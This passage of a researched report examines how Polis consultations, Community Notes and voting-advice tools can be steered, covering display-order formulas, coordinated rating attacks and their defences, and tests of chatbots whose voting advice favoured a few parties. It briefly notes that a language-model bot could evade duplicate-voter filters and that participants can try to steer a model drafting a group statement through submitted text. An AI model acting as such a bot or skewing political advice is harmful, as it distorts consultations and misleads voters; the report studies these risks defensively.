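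Participants disagreed more often with the organisers' opening statements (29.4 percent of votes) than with one another's statements (17.0 percent). Organisers therefore do not seem to have filled their conversations with statements that everyone would accept, though they still chose what people disagreed about.

Organisers also decide which submitted statements other participants can see. In about half of the conversations, new statements stayed hidden until the organiser approved them. In the rest, they appeared at once, but the organiser could remove them. Organisers rejected about 45 percent of all submitted statements, though a few very large conversations account for much of that figure, and the typical organiser rejected a smaller share. Polis does not tell participants what happened to their statements, so someone whose statement was rejected may assume that nobody liked it.

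An organiser could reject statements to hide criticism, but Gelauff found little sign of this. Among statements with at least ten votes, rejected ones drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement than comparable statements that stayed in. Most of the difference came from passes, and disagreement was not significantly higher. This suggests that organisers mostly removed statements that people found unclear or irrelevant. The comparison excludes statements that organisers rejected before anyone could vote on them, which is where censorship would be easiest.

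### Why Polis shows some statements more often

Few participants vote on everything, so the order of the statements determines which ones collect votes. Polis picks the next statement at random, but gives some a better chance than others, in proportion to this priority:

priority = [(1 − p) × a × (1 + E) × bonus]²

Here p is the share of voters who passed and a is the share who agreed. Polis smooths both shares by adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator, as in its measure of consensus. E is the statement's distance from the centre of the opinion map, so statements that separate the groups get a higher priority. The bonus, which favours new statements, starts at 9, falls to 3 after ten votes and then approaches 1.

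The formula includes the share who agreed but not the share who disagreed. Suppose two statements have ten votes each and are the same distance from the centre. If everyone agreed with the first and disagreed with the second, a is 11/12 for the first and 1/12 for the second. The first value is 11 times the second, so after squaring, the first statement is 121 times as likely to appear. With 30 votes each, it would be 961 times as likely.

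Few statements are so one-sided, but the effect is noticeable with ordinary votes too. If seven out of ten residents support the bypass, "Build the bypass" has an a of 8/12 and "Do not build the bypass" has an a of 4/12. Polis would show the first version four times as often, although both concern the same proposal. Early passes can also hold a statement back for a long time, because it then rarely appears and has little chance to recover.

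Favouring popular statements in the display order may help participants find common ground sooner, but it also partly explains a high level of agreement in a report. The order affects which statements get enough votes to be worth reporting, though it doesn't change anyone's answer to a given statement.

From March 2025 to July 2026, an error in the software gave statements roughly equal chances of appearing. Gelauff suggests using the error as a natural experiment, comparing consultations from that period with those before and after. If agreement was lower during that period, the usual formula for choosing which statements to show probably accounts for some of the agreement that Polis reports.

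### Coordinated rating on Community Notes

Bridging makes it hard for a large group of like-minded people to get a note shown on Community Notes. But the algorithm infers raters' positions only from their past ratings, so someone who controls several accounts could have them disagree on earlier notes and then agree on a particular one.

In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated coordinated rating with past data from X. Among notes that had at least ten ratings and scored below the median, up to 10.7 percent could have reached the threshold for display with fewer than ten coordinated ratings. None of the notes with the lowest scores, which X classes as not helpful, could have done so. They also proved that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score.

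The simulation tested only the core model, without the other checks that X applies, so it does not show how many such notes would have appeared on X. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at xAI. They know the system well, but they have an interest in showing that its defences work.

X looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar and can ignore them. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters and requires a minimum number of helpful ratings from each side of the axis. This research also led X to compare a note's overall score with its score among contributors X had asked to rate it. If the two scores differ too much, X does not display the note. A coordinated group can choose which notes to rate, but not which notes X will ask its members about. If X asked one contributor in a hundred, the group would need about a hundred times as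 many accounts to have the same influence.

Stricter checks have a price, because they can delay accurate notes or exclude honest raters. The quality-weighted model proposed by Goyal and colleagues tries to avoid this. It replaces the note term in the standard formula with a product:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + (rater's sensitivity × note quality) + (rater position × note position)

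Sensitivity is 1 for an average rater and falls towards 0 for someone whose ratings don't reflect quality. In a test with real ratings, the researchers turned some raters into partisans, random clickers or people who found everything helpful. The model gave these raters an average sensitivity of about 0.5 to 0.6, while the others stayed at about 1 or slightly above. When simulated groups tried to lower the scores of good notes from the other side, the squared change in those scores was 8 to 39 percent smaller than in the standard model.

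The attacks therefore still had most of their effect. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that people could also build up a good record and then misuse it. Unequal weights could also be unfair, since an expert who notices a flaw others missed may at first look like a careless rater. The researchers reply that Community Notes collects information and is not an election, so it makes sense to give more weight to people with a good record. That argument would be much weaker for a town's consultation, where residents are saying what they want and nobody's wishes are more accurate than anyone else's.

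### Duplicate and automated participants

Fake users do little harm on a voting advice application such as Smartvote, which compares each voter only with the candidates. A thousand invented voters would not change anyone else's recommendations, though they would spoil research based on the data. On Polis, however, every participant affects the map, the groups and the scores.

Small groups are the easiest to distort, so a measure designed to protect minorities also gives extra influence to anyone who can pose as a member of one. In the earlier example of 80 drivers and 20 cyclists, statement B had 61 percent support overall and a group-informed consensus score of 0.38. If ten duplicate participants ended up in the cyclists' group and voted against B, overall support would fall only to 55 percent, but the smoothed share of supporters among cyclists would fall from 0.64 to 0.44 and the consensus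 score from 0.38 to 0.26.

Gelauff excluded two of 271 conversations because of doubts about the integrity of the votes. This suggests that crude manipulation is rare, but careful manipulation might not be detectable in the files. Simple filters catch only careless behaviour. Berdoz and colleagues removed Smartvote users who had given more than 14 identical answers in a row, about 0.1 percent of the data, but a program that used a language model to give varied and consistent answers would pass this test.

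When a language model drafts the group's common statement, participants can also try to influence the model through the text they submit. Gudiño-Rosero studied this risk and ways to detect and resist it.

### Chatbots as voting advisers

A voter can also ask a general-purpose chatbot whom to vote for. The chatbot uses no fixed questionnaire or published formula, and the company that trained it may not know which parties its answers favour.

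The Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat before the parliamentary election of October 2025. It gave them 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025). Accurate advice would have spread the recommendations fairly evenly, because every party had the same number of profiles, but two parties came first in more than 56 percent of cases. The far-right PVV accounted for 30 percent and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA for 25 percent (Dutch News, *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns*, 2025).

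With one chatbot, the two parties' combined share was over 80 percent, according to *AP warns* (2025), a press release from the authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Other parties, such as the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly. The project's manager, Joost van der Burgt, suggested that a chatbot identifies which side a voter is on and then names the party that seems the safest choice on that side. The authority asked companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice.

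A later German test was more favourable. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the positions of 6,022 voters in the 2025 federal election on taxes, immigration and climate change, and how much each issue mattered to them. Its advice agreed with that of a conventional matching formula for just under 70 percent of voters. It recommended a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for to a slim majority, and one further away to just over 10 percent. People with little interest in politics or little formal education, whom voting advice applications seldom reach, stood to gain the most.

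But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, two smaller parties on the left. Some of the disagreement may come from the formula, which simply adds up the differences on only three issues. As the Smartvote study showed, another formula would have produced different advice. A voter can at least look up how a formula reached its result, but Atkinson and Saproza consider the causes of Gemini's bias extremely difficult to trace.

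Chatbots do better when they have reliable documents. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash short passages on the positions of German and Dutch parties, then asked about those positions. Other language models graded the answers for accuracy, neutrality and appropriate caution. In the German test, the average score was 97 percent when the evidence was clear. It fell to 86 percent when the relevant passage was missing, 85 percent when it was vague and 80 percent when two passages contradicted each other. The results also changed with the parties' names and the language of the answer, which suggests that the models relied partly on what they already associated with each party.

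The German chatbot wahl.chat tries to avoid such problems by answering from party manifestos and telling users when a manifesto does not cover their question. Explaining what parties want is less ambitious than choosing one for a voter, and users can check the answers against the manifestos.

### Whether openness exposes steering

Researchers have already found several problems by using open code and published votes. Gelauff traced the display error by reading Polis's code, and both studies of coordinated rating used the code and ratings that X publishes. But Polis's code was public throughout the 16 months in which the error affected consultations, so openness helps only if someone checks. It also helps attackers, who can study the same code and data. Selvam and colleagues see no way to prevent this without giving up some of the transparency that made their own research possible.

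Outsiders can check organisers and operators with little loss of privacy for participants, because a log of the organiser's decisions would not reveal how anyone voted. To find out whether an organiser hid one side's statements, they need the statements, the time of each decision to accept or reject them, and the settings in force. The Polis export includes the final status of each statement but not when the organiser made the decision or whether the settings changed. Gelauff recommends that platforms record this information, along with each statement's chance of appearing.

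Voting advice applications are even easier to check, because candidates publish their answers and anyone can test the formula on invented voters. The Dutch authority tested chatbots in the same way, without any real person's data. Measuring how much a bias affects the actual public requires real users' answers, but these don't have to be published. Politools keeps Smartvote users' answers private and gives researchers access on request, which was enough for Berdoz and colleagues to find the weaknesses.

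Duplicate voters and coordinated groups are harder to detect without exposing people, because the evidence is in the same rows and voting times that could identify Ben. Even with this data, outsiders could not tell whether ten similar rows came from one person or from ten members of a cycling club who had followed the same advice.
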